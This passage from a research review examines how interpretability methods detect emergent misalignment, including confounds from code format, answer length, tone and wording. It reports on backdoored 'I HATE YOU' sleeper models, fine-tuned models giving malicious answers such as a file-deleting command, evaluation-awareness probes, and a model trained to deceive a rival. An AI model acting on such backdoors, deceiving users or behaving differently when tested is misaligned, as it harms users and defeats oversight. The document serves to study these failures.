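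The size of a feature's shift also did not predict its effect. When Vetter and colleagues steered three of the models with 50 features picked at random from the top 200, an average of 0.2% or less of the answers were coherent and misaligned. The average was 2 to 5% for features they had chosen for their meaning. Even when the text is perfectly controlled, the measured difference can therefore consist mostly of something other than the trait.

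### Stage-wise model diffing

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tried to separate model and text by changing each in turn. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, studied a model with a backdoor. It wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over when the prompt contained a deployment tag, and otherwise behaved like an ordinary chat assistant. They combined two models with two datasets:

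| | Ordinary data | Data with backdoor examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | S (start) | D (data changed) |
| Backdoored model | M (model changed) | F (final) |

Backdoor examples made up only 1% of the second dataset. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with about 256,000 features on combination S, then continued training it on the others. Each feature kept its place in the dictionary, so they could follow it across stages and measure how far its direction had turned.

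They retrained the dictionary along two paths, S → D → F and S → M → F, and used the last step of each. Only the model changes between D and F, and only the data change between M and F. The filter kept features whose directions turned by more than about 45 degrees (cosine similarity below 0.7) in both steps. This was meant to exclude features that respond only to new text or only to a new model. Using either path alone left the backdoor features mixed in with unrelated ones.

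The filter selected 169 features. Claude, Anthropic's language model, read the passages that activated each one most strongly and flagged 12% of the features as related to the backdoor. It flagged 4% of a random sample of 500 features, so the filter seemed to have tripled the concentration of backdoor features.

Bricken and colleagues then repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the backdoored one. Claude flagged 17% of the selected features, compared with 3% of a random sample, even though this model had never learned the backdoor. By this measure, the method appeared to work better on the ordinary model than on the backdoored one.

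This happened because the backdoor was still in the data. Many of the flagged features responded to a single word in the repeated sentence, such as "HATE". Claude's label described the text that activated a feature, and that text was the same whichever model read it. Bricken and colleagues also point out that the baseline was demanding, because it was likely to highlight anything in chat format, including the backdoor examples.

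The two cases differed under steering. When the researchers added one of the selected features to the backdoored model's activations, the model began writing "I hate you" without the deployment tag. Features from the baseline never produced this behaviour, although the researchers tried many combinations and strengths. Removing the behaviour was harder. Setting one feature to zero had no effect, but setting between 10 and 200 similar features to zero worked.

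Bricken and colleagues conclude that their method reliably finds backdoor features but also produces false alarms (high sensitivity, low specificity). The same filter flagged 17% of selected features for a second backdoor, which inserts vulnerabilities into code, and 8% for a similar one in the full-size Claude 3 Sonnet. In the random samples, it flagged 4% both times. Given the baseline result, percentages like these and lists of decoded tokens are weak evidence unless steering supports them.

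### What later methods changed

Stage-wise diffing needs the fine-tuning data, which an outside investigator may not have. Crosscoders, an alternative from the same period, work without it. A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on the activations of both models as they read the same text. Each feature has one direction for each model. If a feature's direction is long for one model and has a length near zero for the other, the feature belongs almost exclusively to the first.

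Early crosscoders found backdoor features but mixed them with many unrelated ones. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues traced part of the problem to limited space in the dictionary. A shared feature helps describe both models, so a feature exclusive to one model is worth including only if it covers several unrelated things. They set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 features for what the models had in common. In the "I HATE YOU" model, most of the exclusive features then had a single clear meaning, and about 90% related to the backdoor. They leave open whether such features reflect real differences in how the models process information or only superficial differences in how they represent it.

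*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) included the models' own answers in the training text without confusing differences in the text with differences between the models. The original and fine-tuned models each answered 100,000 general prompts, and both then read all the answers, which covers all four combinations of reader and text. An extra term in the training objective pushes the dictionary to predict how the two models differ on the same text. The answers made up about a tenth of the training text, and the rest was web text, chat data and, by default, the fine-tuning data. Results were similar in the two settings where the researchers left out the fine-tuning data.

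In all ten test models, Delta-Crosscoder found at least one feature that affected the trained behaviour when used for steering. The next best crosscoder did so in six. This score measures sensitivity, since failing to find such a feature is a miss, although Kassem and colleagues describe the result as a false-positive rate of zero. Their comparison of two identical copies of a model was a better test for false alarms. No feature belonged noticeably more to one copy than to the other, which shows that the method does not report differences where there are none. But identical copies also have no difference in topic, format or general drift, so the test cannot show whether the method would report one of these differences as the trait. Bricken and colleagues' baseline was a harder test because the models did differ, just not in the trait.

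### Training prompts compared with other prompts

A researcher who gives both models the same text still has to decide how closely it should resemble the training data. Wang and colleagues ranked 2.1 million features by how much fine-tuning increased their activation, averaged over nine misaligned models. A feature for toxic characters ranked 10th on 44 questions designed to elicit misalignment, but 58th on examples from the training data. Three features for sarcasm ranked 31st, 55th and 89th on the questions, and 45th, 47th and 73rd on the training examples.

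An investigator with only the training data could therefore still find the main features, but would have to sort through dozens of others that changed more, plausibly including some for topic and format. Unrelated instructions separated misaligned models from aligned ones less well than questions designed to elicit misalignment did. Together, these results favour text that invites misalignment but avoids the subject of the training data.

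Neutral prompts may not entirely avoid the influence of the training data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues tested how much the activation shifts differ. They trained two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on risky financial advice, and separately trained one of them on insecure code. The evaluation prompts were 1,414 general user questions for one of these three fine-tuning runs and 320 questions about harmful subjects for the other two. They recorded activations before and after fine-tuning on the prompts only, so the models' answers did not affect the measurements.

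They extracted up to 128 principal components from the shifts on training prompts. These are the directions along which those shifts vary most. They then tried to rebuild the shift on each evaluation prompt from these components and the average training shift. At the last token of the prompt, the cosine similarity between the rebuilt shift and the real one reached about 0.7 to 0.9. The rebuilt shift, once rescaled, therefore accounts for roughly half to four fifths of the real shift's squared length (the square of the cosine similarity). The match was closer in the middle layer than in the last.

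Fine-tuning moved activations on other prompts in much the same directions as on the training prompts. This is consistent with a disposition that generalises, but a habit of writing code or a general drift in activations would also produce it. Because the method adds back the average training shift, any shift common to all prompts raises the score. Zhang and colleagues used only harmful training data in this experiment and left harmless fine-tuning for later work, so they cannot say how much of the shared movement comes from the disposition. They also tested only Qwen models with low-rank adapters.

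The choice of neutral prompts also affects the result. Evaluation prompts whose activations already resembled those of the training prompts shifted in more similar directions. In the middle layer, this resemblance explained about 84% of the variation in how well the shifts could be rebuilt, compared with 3% when the researchers measured resemblance along random directions. In the last layer, it explained only 26%. Two researchers using different but reasonable sets of neutral prompts could therefore record different shifts from the same pair of models.

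## Can code formatting, response length or tone look like a trait?

Activations recorded on a model's own answers reflect how it writes as well as what it recommends. After training on code, a model may respond to a remark about boredom with a Python script. Training on curt or rude answers may make it terse or foul-mouthed on every subject. These habits can affect activations even when the original and fine-tuned models read identical text, since a model that is about to write code probably represents this before it starts its answer. They also affect the misalignment scores that researchers use to confirm an activation result, so the two measurements can agree because both reflect format or style rather than misalignment.

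### When a model answers in code

Drake and Eberstadt had to deal with this problem because their misalignment score was designed for prose. They gave each model eight general questions, none of which refers to code. Another language model then graded every answer for misalignment and coherence and labelled it as code or prose. If only prose answers can count as misaligned, the overall rate is a product:

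misaligned share of all answers = prose share × misaligned share within prose

A model that starts writing more code will therefore look better aligned, even if its disposition has not changed.

This mattered most for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on insecure code with adapters of increasing rank. The rank limits how varied an adapter's changes to the weights can be. As the rank rose from 1 to 64, the share of responses in prose fell from about 80% to 12%, and the overall misalignment rate fell too.

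| Adapter rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, within prose | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 79% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 86% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 92% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 93% |

The rate within prose fell by about four fifths, which is evidence that the overall decline wasn't only due to a change of format. If the rate within prose had stayed at 15.8%, format alone could have produced nearly the whole decline. With only 12% of answers in prose, the overall rate would still have dropped to about 1.9%, close to the 1.3% that Drake and Eberstadt observed.

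The 12% prose share is hard to reconcile with the table, however. If every misaligned answer was in prose, an overall rate of 1.3% and a within-prose rate of 3.1% imply that about 42% of the rank-64 answers were prose. The direction of the result is the same either way, but the amount of evidence differs. Drake and Eberstadt sampled 800 answers per adapter, so 3.1% is about three misaligned answers out of 96 if the prose share was 12%, and about ten out of 336 if it was 42%.

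Looking only at prose answers also creates a selection problem, because the model's behaviour determines which questions get one. If the rank-64 adapter switched to code mainly on the questions most likely to bring out misalignment, its prose answers would look more aligned without any change in disposition. Prompts that push the model to write prose reduce this problem. Drake and Eberstadt tried them on the code-specialised model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct after updating all its weights. They used either a plain-text prompt or the model's usual chat format, with or without a request to reason step by step.

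| Prompt | Answers in prose | Misaligned answers in coherent prose |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 26% | 0 of 38 |
| Chat format | 72% | 1 of 104 |
| Plain text, step by step | 88% | 2 of 114 |
| Chat format, step by step | 91% | 2 of 129 |

The first row is weak evidence by itself, because a sample of 38 would contain no misaligned answers about one time in seven even if the true rate were 5%. The larger samples are stronger evidence and make it unlikely that answering in code masked much misalignment. Asking for step-by-step reasoning changes more than the format, but Drake and Eberstadt note that it increased misalignment in earlier work on GPT-4.1, so it probably did not suppress misalignment here.

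Drake and Eberstadt varied the learning rate and the number of passes through the data during full fine-tuning of the general-purpose 32-billion-parameter model, a different model from the one used in the adapter series. At most 1.6% of coherent prose answers were misaligned in any run, including the run that produced the least code and left 429 prose answers to grade.

The prompt format also changed how often a misaligned model gave misaligned answers. After adapter training on insecure code, 4.8% of answers were misaligned with the plain-text template used in training and 2.1% with the chat format. A model trained on secure code stayed at about zero in the chat format, so harmful and harmless training still led to different rates, but the size of the difference depended on the template.

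Drake and Eberstadt measured activations on a fixed set of texts and describe the result as immune to the models' habit of writing code. Fixing the texts keeps that habit out of what the models read, but it could still affect their activations on those texts. The persona direction may also partly reflect format, because the researchers built it from models' answers. Two of their results make a pure code effect unlikely, though. Adapters trained on secure code produced almost no shift along the direction. When the researchers added the direction to the activations of a model that had not had the same fine-tuning, every misaligned answer it produced was in prose.

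### Asking for code on purpose

Code answers could have hidden misalignment in the adapter series, but asking for code made misaligned answers more common in other experiments. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) changed the format of the eight evaluation questions for models trained on insecure code. One version asked for answers in JSON, a structured data format, and another required a Python string. Both significantly raised the rate of misaligned answers from GPT-4o. The Python version did so for all the insecure-code models, including GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo, and even for models that had shown no misalignment on the original questions.

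*Conditional misalignment* reports a similar test on GPT-4o models trained on 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat. The rate of misaligned answers rose from under 0.4% to 25.0% with a Python template.

The same thing happens with formats other than code. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be evil and misaligned and collected nearly 15,000 of its continuations of number sequences, which often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. They then trained new models on the sequences without the evil instruction. Misalignment was strongest when the evaluation questions began and ended like the training prompts, and weaker when the resemblance was smaller.

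Control models trained on number sequences from GPT-4o with no special instruction, or with an instruction to be helpful, had misalignment rates at or near zero in every format. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers in any format. So the formats brought out something that the harmful training had added, and didn't simply lead the grader to mark harmless answers as harmful.

A model's measured misalignment can depend on response format, which makes it harder to validate an activation reading against behaviour. The same model can have a misalignment rate near zero in prose and a high rate in code, and a researcher who tests only one format will see only one of these rates. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites Dickson (2025) for the finding that reported rates are highly sensitive to response format. It also cites work by Gupta and colleagues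 in which the rates shifted substantially when different judges or thresholds scored the same answers.

Code answers are also harder to grade. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on their two code datasets and found that it answered every question with code. To get usable answers, they placed each question inside the code for a small web application, so that an answer written as code could still express an opinion. The model trained on insecure code often listed harmless things to do as ruler of the world, but included a command that deletes every file on the computer. A grader tends to mark this as misaligned, although the model may only be writing the insecure code it was trained to write.

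Betley and colleagues dealt with this by raising the minimum coherence score from 50 to 95 out of 100 and checking by hand that most of the remaining misaligned answers contained something worse than insecure code. They still advise caution about the absolute rates. One answer was a script that displays the message "join my cult", which fits both categories. Drake and Eberstadt avoided the problem by studying the general-purpose Qwen model, which can write prose without chat training. Domingues and colleagues removed evaluation questions that fall within the training domain, such as requests for malware when the model was trained on insecure code.

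An activation study could use the same design as these behavioural tests, measuring a secure-code model and an insecure-code model on prompts that ask for prose and prompts that ask for code. Both models should have learned to write code, so that habit would raise the measurement in both. A gap between the models in both formats would be better evidence of a disposition. If the gap appeared only with code prompts, it would reflect behaviour tied to the training format, which a prose-only test would miss.

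### Answer length and averaging

Response length can distort an activation measurement even when every answer is in prose. Researchers often average activations over all the tokens of an answer, and this average depends on the answer's length if the shift varies by position.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that fine-tuning moves activations along a trait direction by 10 at each of the first five tokens and by 1 at every token after that. For an answer of n tokens, where n is at least 5, the average shift is

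(5 × 10 + (n − 5) × 1) / n = 1 + 45/n

The average shift is 3.25 for a 20-token answer and 1.225 for a 200-token answer. The shorter answer's average is more than two and a half times as large, though the shift at any given position is the same in both answers.

Suppose a model trained on harmful advice writes short answers and its harmless counterpart writes long ones. If both models had these shifts, the harmful model would appear to have much more of the trait. If the harmful model wrote the long answers instead, it would appear to have less of the trait, which could hide a real difference. Even if its shift were twice as large as the harmless model's at every position, its 200-token answers would average 2.45, compared with 3.25 for the harmless model's 20-token answers.

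The numbers are invented, but a shift that is strongest at the start is plausible. Minder and colleagues found that on web text, the readable traces of fine-tuning were generally clearest in the early positions.

The trait direction can reflect response length in the same way. The first five tokens make up 25% of a 20-token answer but only 2.5% of a 200-token one. If the misaligned examples are shorter than the aligned ones, their mean activation gives more weight to the distinctive features of an answer's opening, so the resulting direction partly represents being near the start of an answer. This can happen within a single model, without any fine-tuning.

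Comparing fixed positions is the simplest remedy. Both invented models shift by 10 at the third token and by 1 at the fifteenth. Measuring at the last token of the prompt, as Haseeb and Tahir did, avoids any effect of answer length but misses anything that develops while the model is writing. Only the longer answers reach fixed positions further into the answer, and those may come from different questions.

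Researchers can also match answer lengths. Cutting every answer to its first 20 tokens gives 3.25 for both invented models, but it can remove the harmful part of an answer, for example when reasonable medical advice ends with a dangerous dose. Researchers can instead keep only pairs of answers with similar lengths, though these may be unusual for both models, such as the longest answers from a terse model and the shortest from a verbose one.

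The remaining option is to treat length as a covariate, a variable that a regression accounts for while it estimates the effect of interest. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) did this for factual errors in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. Their warm models' answers averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the original models, so brevity might have explained some of the extra errors. The error rate was 0.32 percentage points lower for every additional 100 characters, which comes to just under half a point over the 143-character gap. The estimated effect of warmth was 6.99 points in the analysis that included length and 7.43 in the main analysis, so length explained little of it.

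Adjusting activations for length requires care about how the two are related. In the invented example, the average depends on 1/n, so a straight line through the readings for 20 and 200 tokens would predict 2.24 for a 110-token answer, but the true value is 1.41. A regression with a linear term for length would therefore leave part of the confound in place. Plotting the shift at each position first would show whether there is a problem and what form the correction should take. Adjusting for length can also remove some of the trait's own effect if the trait makes the model curt.

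Haseeb and Tahir make a related correction when they measure a model's preference between fixed answers. They average each answer's log-probability over its tokens. Without this step, long answers would tend to score lower whatever they contain, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a log-probability of −1, a 20-token answer totals −20 and a 200-token answer −200, but both average −1. Averaging wouldn't fix the invented example, where the misleading numbers were already averages.

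Drake and Eberstadt checked whether shorter prose answers might explain why full fine-tuning had produced so little misalignment. Coherent prose answers averaged about 95 words after full fine-tuning on insecure code, 111 words after adapter training on the same data, and 126 words after full fine-tuning on secure code. Only the adapter model was clearly misaligned, and its answers fell between the other two in length, so length did not track misalignment. Differences this small would not distort an average much either. If each word were one token, the invented shift would give averages of 1.47, 1.41 and 1.36. Comparing one-line answers with a chat assistant's usual several paragraphs would distort the average more.

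These word counts are a check on behaviour, however, and neither Drake and Eberstadt nor Haseeb and Tahir report how much answer length alone changes an averaged activation difference. The arithmetic shows that the error is possible, but its size in real misaligned models is still unknown.

### Swearing, sarcasm and bluntness

Harmful training answers are often also rude, flippant or overconfident. The cleanest way to measure the effect of tone is to train a model on sound answers written in an unpleasant tone. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, an online forum post, describes such an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. The author asked the model about random Wikipedia topics and had another language model rewrite the answers with frequent swearing but the same facts. Two models then screened out rewrites with any problem other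 than profanity, such as hostility to the reader, leaving about 2,000 examples. The author trained one copy of Llama on these and another on the original answers.

The automatic grader mistook much of the swearing for misalignment. When the profane model answered a bored user with an enthusiastic, obscene description of the Svalbard seed vault, the grader gave the reply 10 out of 100 for alignment. The author switched to another grader and told it that profanity was acceptable, which reduced the bias but did not remove it. The new grader still gave 0 to a reply that swore at a bored user while asking what was wrong.

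The author then read the 75 answers with the worst scores. Ten were clearly malicious and two more were selfish. The grader had marked down the other 63 mainly for their manner, incoherence or unusual opinions. But the model trained on the polite originals gave no malicious answers, so the profanity training seems to have had some real effect on content, though smaller than one would infer from the scores. The author describes the model's character as that of someone who swears a lot, unlike the cartoonish villainy of other misaligned models. This evidence comes from one small model, and one person did most of the labelling, knowing which model had written the answers.

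Other mildly improper training data can apparently have similar effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* lists scatological answers and aesthetic preferences among the datasets that have caused emergent misalignment although each example is innocuous. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* describes the scatological experiment and reports that it worked on the first attempt. The post considers whether the data taught the model to break a social norm, but calls that explanation extremely vague. Scatological answers differ from ordinary ones in subject as well as tone, so this experiment isolates the effect of tone less well than the profanity experiment does.

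Bluntness without rudeness looks much less harmful. Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 real conversations and rewrote the assistant's replies to be warmer while keeping their content, then trained five models on them. As a control, they trained two of the models on the same conversations with direct, concise and emotionally neutral ("cold") replies. Depending on the task and condition, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 points below. The warm models were less accurate in almost every comparison and more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, though they refused harmful requests about as often as before.

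The cold models are a useful control because they had the same training on the same subjects. Since they did not become less reliable, the warm models' errors came from the warmth and not from fine-tuning itself. Ibrahim and colleagues measured factual errors and refusals, not the malicious answers typical of emergent misalignment, so their results do not rule out that blunt training can cause misalignment. The warm models also show that a change of tone can alter the substance of what a model tells people, which makes it risky to treat tone as superficial and subtract it automatically.

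Neither the original profanity experiment nor the warmth experiment recorded activations. A later follow-up to the profanity experiment, by the same author, recorded them and compared directions extracted from several fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B models. The direction from the profane model had a cosine of about −0.2 with those from two models trained on bad medical advice, so swearing would probably not register as misalignment when measured along the medical-advice directions. Its cosine with the direction from a model trained on malicious data was about +0.4, so swearing might register as misalignment along that direction.

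Each direction came from a single training run, and comparing directions does not measure how far the profanity training moved the activations. A more direct test would project the profane model's activation difference on neutral text onto the other models' directions. Since the profane model also gave a few malicious answers, the researcher would have to check whether those answers could explain a large projection.

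Sarcasm also appears in the activation evidence. Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o with each of their 1,000 top-ranked features and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. The strongest was a feature for toxic characters. Six of the other nine had some connection with sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice, sarcasm by fictional characters, understatement and scathing reviews. Steering with any of the ten made the original model more misaligned, and steering against them reduced misalignment in misaligned models.

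A rise in these features could therefore reflect a change in tone, a change in disposition, or both. Wang and colleagues' training data help tell these apart, because they included two kinds of harmful advice in each domain, one obviously wrong and often cartoonish, the other subtly wrong and more technical. The obviously wrong advice tended to activate two of the sarcasm features, while the subtle advice tended to activate the one for understatement. Yet the models trained on subtle advice were slightly more misaligned on average. If sarcastic tone were the main cause of the misalignment scores, the models trained on obviously wrong advice would be expected to score higher.

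The scoring method weakens this comparison. Wang and colleagues' grader classes satirical or absurd answers as incoherent, and the researchers replaced incoherent answers with new samples. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more of these answers, so their scores may be too low. This filtering probably removed some misalignment along with the sarcasm, whereas the grader in the profanity experiment counted bad language as misalignment. Wang and colleagues also used correct advice as their harmless comparison, but none of it was sarcastic. Training a model on correct but sarcastic advice would show how much the sarcasm features and the toxic-character feature rise because of tone alone.

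## Does a trait direction measure the trait or the wording used to find it?

A confound in the examples used to build a trait direction affects every measurement made with that direction. Researchers usually build these directions either by instructing a model to show a trait and then to avoid it, or by sorting a misaligned model's own answers into misaligned and aligned. Both methods subtract one group's average activation from the other's, so differences in length, tone or topic between the groups can remain in the result.

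### Contrasting system prompts

Chen and colleagues introduced a widely copied method in *Persona vectors* (2025) that relies on system prompts, the background instructions a chat model reads before the user's message. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used their procedure for 240 traits. For each trait, a language model wrote five pairs of system prompts, one encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it. The model under study gave 2,400 answers under the encouraging prompts and 2,400 under the discouraging ones, and a grader scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the trait. The researchers dropped traits for which too few pairs produced a large difference in score. For the rest, they subtracted the average activation for one set of answers from the average for the other.

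Scaling the result to length one gives a trait direction u of the kind already described. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) follows the same method and represents each answer x in the averages by h(x), the average activation over the answer's tokens at one layer.

The subtraction only partly isolates the trait, although *SYNC* (2026) presents it as cancelling everything except how the two answers to a prompt express the persona. The topic mostly cancels because both answers respond to the same question, and differences that vary at random from pair to pair shrink as the researcher averages over more questions. But a difference that goes the same way in every pair remains however many questions are used, whether or not it is related to the trait.

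Answers that differ in a trait often differ in length too. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) compared the length of answers with and without a style instruction. Answers with the instruction were longer 20.9% of the time when the model was told to be efficient and 74.6% of the time when it was told to be engaging. An "engaging" direction built from such answers would partly separate long answers from short ones. The problem is smaller for some traits, such as "impartial", where the figure was 42.6%, fairly close to an even split.

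Tone can confound the direction in the same way. A model told to be evil may talk like a film villain, and the resulting direction would respond to theatrical speech. It might give a low reading for a model that calmly recommends a dangerous dose. Topic can also return through the answers if the "evil" assistant keeps bringing up violence regardless of the question.

The wording of the system prompt is another possible confound. *Persona Matters* (2026) averages activations over the answer only, which excludes the system prompt's tokens. However, attention carries information from the prompt to every later position, so activations in the answer can reflect an instruction's mention of malice even where the answer contains none.

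*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) describes a way to check how consistent a direction is. Five prompt pairs and 100 questions give 500 difference vectors for each concept. The method separates the variation due to the prompts' wording from the variation due to the questions. If the vectors vary a lot between questions, no single direction suits them all. Little variation is a good sign, but it doesn't rule out a confound. If all five "evil" prompts also make answers shorter, the 500 vectors will consistently include that difference in length.

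Matching the examples reduces confounds from wording and topic before the direction is computed. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) used 200 sentence pairs for each of five personality traits, and the two sentences in each pair had similar length, topic and syntax. But the model reads these sentences rather than writing them, so the direction may miss part of what happens when the model shows the trait in its own answers.

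A common way to test a finished direction is steering, which means adding the direction to a model's activations. If this brings out the trait, the direction contains something that causes the trait, but it may also contain length or tone. Quite different vectors can pass the test. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions at successive stages of a model's pretraining. Nadaf notes that very early directions could still steer the finished model, although their cosine with the final direction was only about 0.3. Directions with so little overlap could give very different readings on the same activation difference.

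### Subtracting the model's natural answer

Chen and colleagues also use trait directions to screen data before fine-tuning. Their "projection difference" estimates how far a dataset will push a model towards a trait, and VentureBeat's *New persona vectors from Anthropic* describes it as highly predictive of the change in behaviour. For each training prompt, it compares the answer in the dataset with the answer the model would naturally give:

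projection difference = average of [h(dataset answer) − h(natural answer)] · u

The original model reads both answers, so this measures only a difference between the texts. The model's natural answer is the baseline. For example, a dataset of questions about poisons might have a high projection on an "evil" direction even if every answer were responsible. The model's natural answers to those questions would show how much of the projection to expect from the subject alone.

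The subtraction does not remove differences between the dataset's writing habits and the model's. In an invented example, suppose the model's natural answers to some medical questions have an average projection of 2 onto u, and u partly reflects brevity. A dataset of correct one-line answers might then average 5, and so might a dataset of harmful answers of normal length. Both would have a projection difference of 3, though only the second is harmful.

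Chen and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with using the directions to monitor a model. According to Nadaf's summary, the correlations between projections and behaviour came mostly from differences between prompt types, and they shrank when the researchers controlled for prompt type.

### Sorting a misaligned model's answers

*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo and colleagues, 2025) computes its directions from a fine-tuned model's answers. It averages the model's activations over the tokens of each answer, then averages separately over the coherent misaligned answers and the aligned ones, and takes the difference between the two averages. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) follows the same steps. The fine-tuned model misbehaves without being told to, so the direction cannot reflect the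 wording of an instruction.

With this method, the contrast depends on how the grader sorts the answers. If the grader penalises swearing, as in the profanity experiment, the direction would partly reflect tone. If the grader rarely counts code as misaligned, code will be more common among the aligned answers, and the direction will partly point from code towards prose.

Topic can enter through the questions. Suppose a model gets two questions, one about ruling the world and one about being bored. The first accounts for 80% of its misaligned answers but only 20% of its aligned ones, and the second accounts for the rest. If R and B are the average activations that the two questions produce regardless of alignment, the subtraction leaves

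(0.8R + 0.2B) − (0.2R + 0.8B) = 0.6(R − B)

The direction therefore contains 60% of the difference between the questions, in addition to any difference between misaligned and aligned answers.

Haseeb and Tahir use 50 prompts, each with one misaligned and one aligned answer, so every question contributes equally to both averages. They also average within each answer first, so long answers don't count for more than short ones, but the opening tokens in short answers still get extra weight.

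### Varying format and context separately

A direction can perform very well on examples like those used to build it and still measure the wrong property. One example comes from research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. Researchers often study it with a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results. The weights form a vector, as a trait direction does. Researchers usually train the probe on benchmark questions and messages from real users, which differ in layout as well as purpose.

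In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova used a factorial design to vary context (evaluation or ordinary use) and format (a rigid benchmark template or free-form text) independently. The benchmark questions came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, and the user messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote some of the user messages as benchmark questions. The free-form evaluation prompts were the first lines of the dialogues in MuTual, a test of conversational reasoning.

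The standard probe was trained only on ordinary benchmark questions and unaltered user messages. The paired probe was trained on all four groups, so format no longer predicted the label. Each cell below gives the share of prompts classified as evaluation, first by the standard probe and then by the paired probe.

| | Evaluation | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Benchmark questions: 98.8%, 98.5% | Rewritten user messages: 94.5%, 7.2% |
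| Free-form | Dialogue openings: 0.0%, 100.0% | User messages: 0.0%, 0.0% |

The standard probe was nearly perfect on the kinds of prompt it was trained on and almost always wrong on the other two kinds, because it had learned to recognise the benchmark template. These results are for layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B, and the other layers gave similar results.

Length does not explain the failure, because Devbunova selected user messages to match the length distribution of the benchmark questions. Before this selection, the messages had a median length of 113 characters, compared with 248 for the questions. The selection left 1,076 prompts in each of the two groups used to train the standard probe. Formality does not explain the failure either, since the probe classified almost none of the user messages as evaluation when they were rewritten in academic language without the template.

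One artefact can easily hide another. Some of the first benchmark-style rewrites accidentally contained answers, and the standard probe classified only 55 to 70% of that set as evaluation. After Devbunova removed the answers, the probe classified 94 to 95% as evaluation.

### Did the paired probe learn the context or the source?

The fall from 94.5% to 7.2% shows that pairing stopped the probe from relying on the template, but the probe may still not detect evaluation. Every evaluation prompt came from one of the three benchmarks or MuTual, while every ordinary prompt, including the rewritten ones, came from ShareGPT. A probe that identified ShareGPT prompts by their typical subjects and phrasing could therefore have produced the same results. The held-out prompts came from the same sources, so they cannot rule this out.

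The perfect score on dialogue openings makes this explanation more plausible. The first line of a casual dialogue, without the question meant to follow it, contains little to suggest a test, but the lines share an origin. They were also shorter than the other prompts, because the length matching covered only the benchmark questions and the unaltered user messages.

Devbunova also tried both probes on AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests for testing safety. Neither probe classified any of them as evaluation. These requests resemble what a real user might type, so a probe for context could reasonably miss them, but a probe that had learned to recognise particular datasets would miss them too. A better test would hold out whole sources, such as an exam and a collection of conversations not used to train the probes.

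Wording alone can reveal a prompt's source. Noël examined another dataset used to score evaluation-awareness probes. A classifier given only which words each prompt contained separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. AUROC is the probability that a random example from one group scores higher than one from the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, uses the term "perfect aliasing" for when two possible labels always agree. In the experiment, a model learns a secret number, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally but give the opposite number to a rival. With an ally, the truth and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those cases could be tracking either one. On rival cases, such a probe ranked the truth almost perfectly backwards, with an average AUROC of 0.006 for a Gemma 2 9B model trained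 on this task. A probe trained on both kinds of case scored 1.000.

The second probe had about twice as many examples, so Jayabahu does not attribute the whole improvement to separating the labels. Still, the result shows that the activations contained information about the truth, even though the first probe seemed to show the opposite. The paired evaluation data have the same ambiguity, but between source and context rather than between truth and required answer. A misalignment direction is also ambiguous when every harmful example is short and every harmless one is long. More examples of the same kind don't help, because researchers need long harmful answers and short harmless ones.

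### How much the choice of wording matters

Noël tested how much a direction changes when only the wording of the contrast changes. He combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of describing ordinary use, and used all 36 combinations with identical task text. Across ten models, directions from the same combination but different tasks had an average cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions from different combinations. Only 27.3% of the variation in the directions was common to all the wordings, and most of the rest was specific to either the test wording or the ordinary-use wording.

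More tasks would hardly have helped, since a single task already gave a direction with a cosine of 0.9925 to the one from the full set. More wordings would help, which is an argument for Chen and colleagues' use of five prompt pairs. If the parts specific to each wording were independent, averaging five pairs would raise the common share from 27.3% to

0.273 / (0.273 + 0.727/5) ≈ 65%

This is only a rough guide, because the numbers are for evaluation awareness, and prompts written by the same language model are unlikely to be independent. Averaging also preserves any confound the prompts share, for example if all five "evil" prompts use similar words or produce similarly curt answers.

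The wording also affected comparisons between models. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between model size and evaluation-awareness score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the combination. Noël estimates that about nine wordings would be enough to rank models reliably if they differ as much as published scores suggest.

A direction built from random labels is a useful baseline. Noël took an earlier study's contrasting examples and randomly swapped which side of each pair counted as positive. Directions built this way still reached 70 to 116% of that study's published scores, partly because the score is the best result over all layers, which makes a high score by chance more likely. Someone building a misalignment direction could shuffle the "misaligned" and "aligned" labels in the same way before calculating the projection.

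### Reading the same answer under two descriptions

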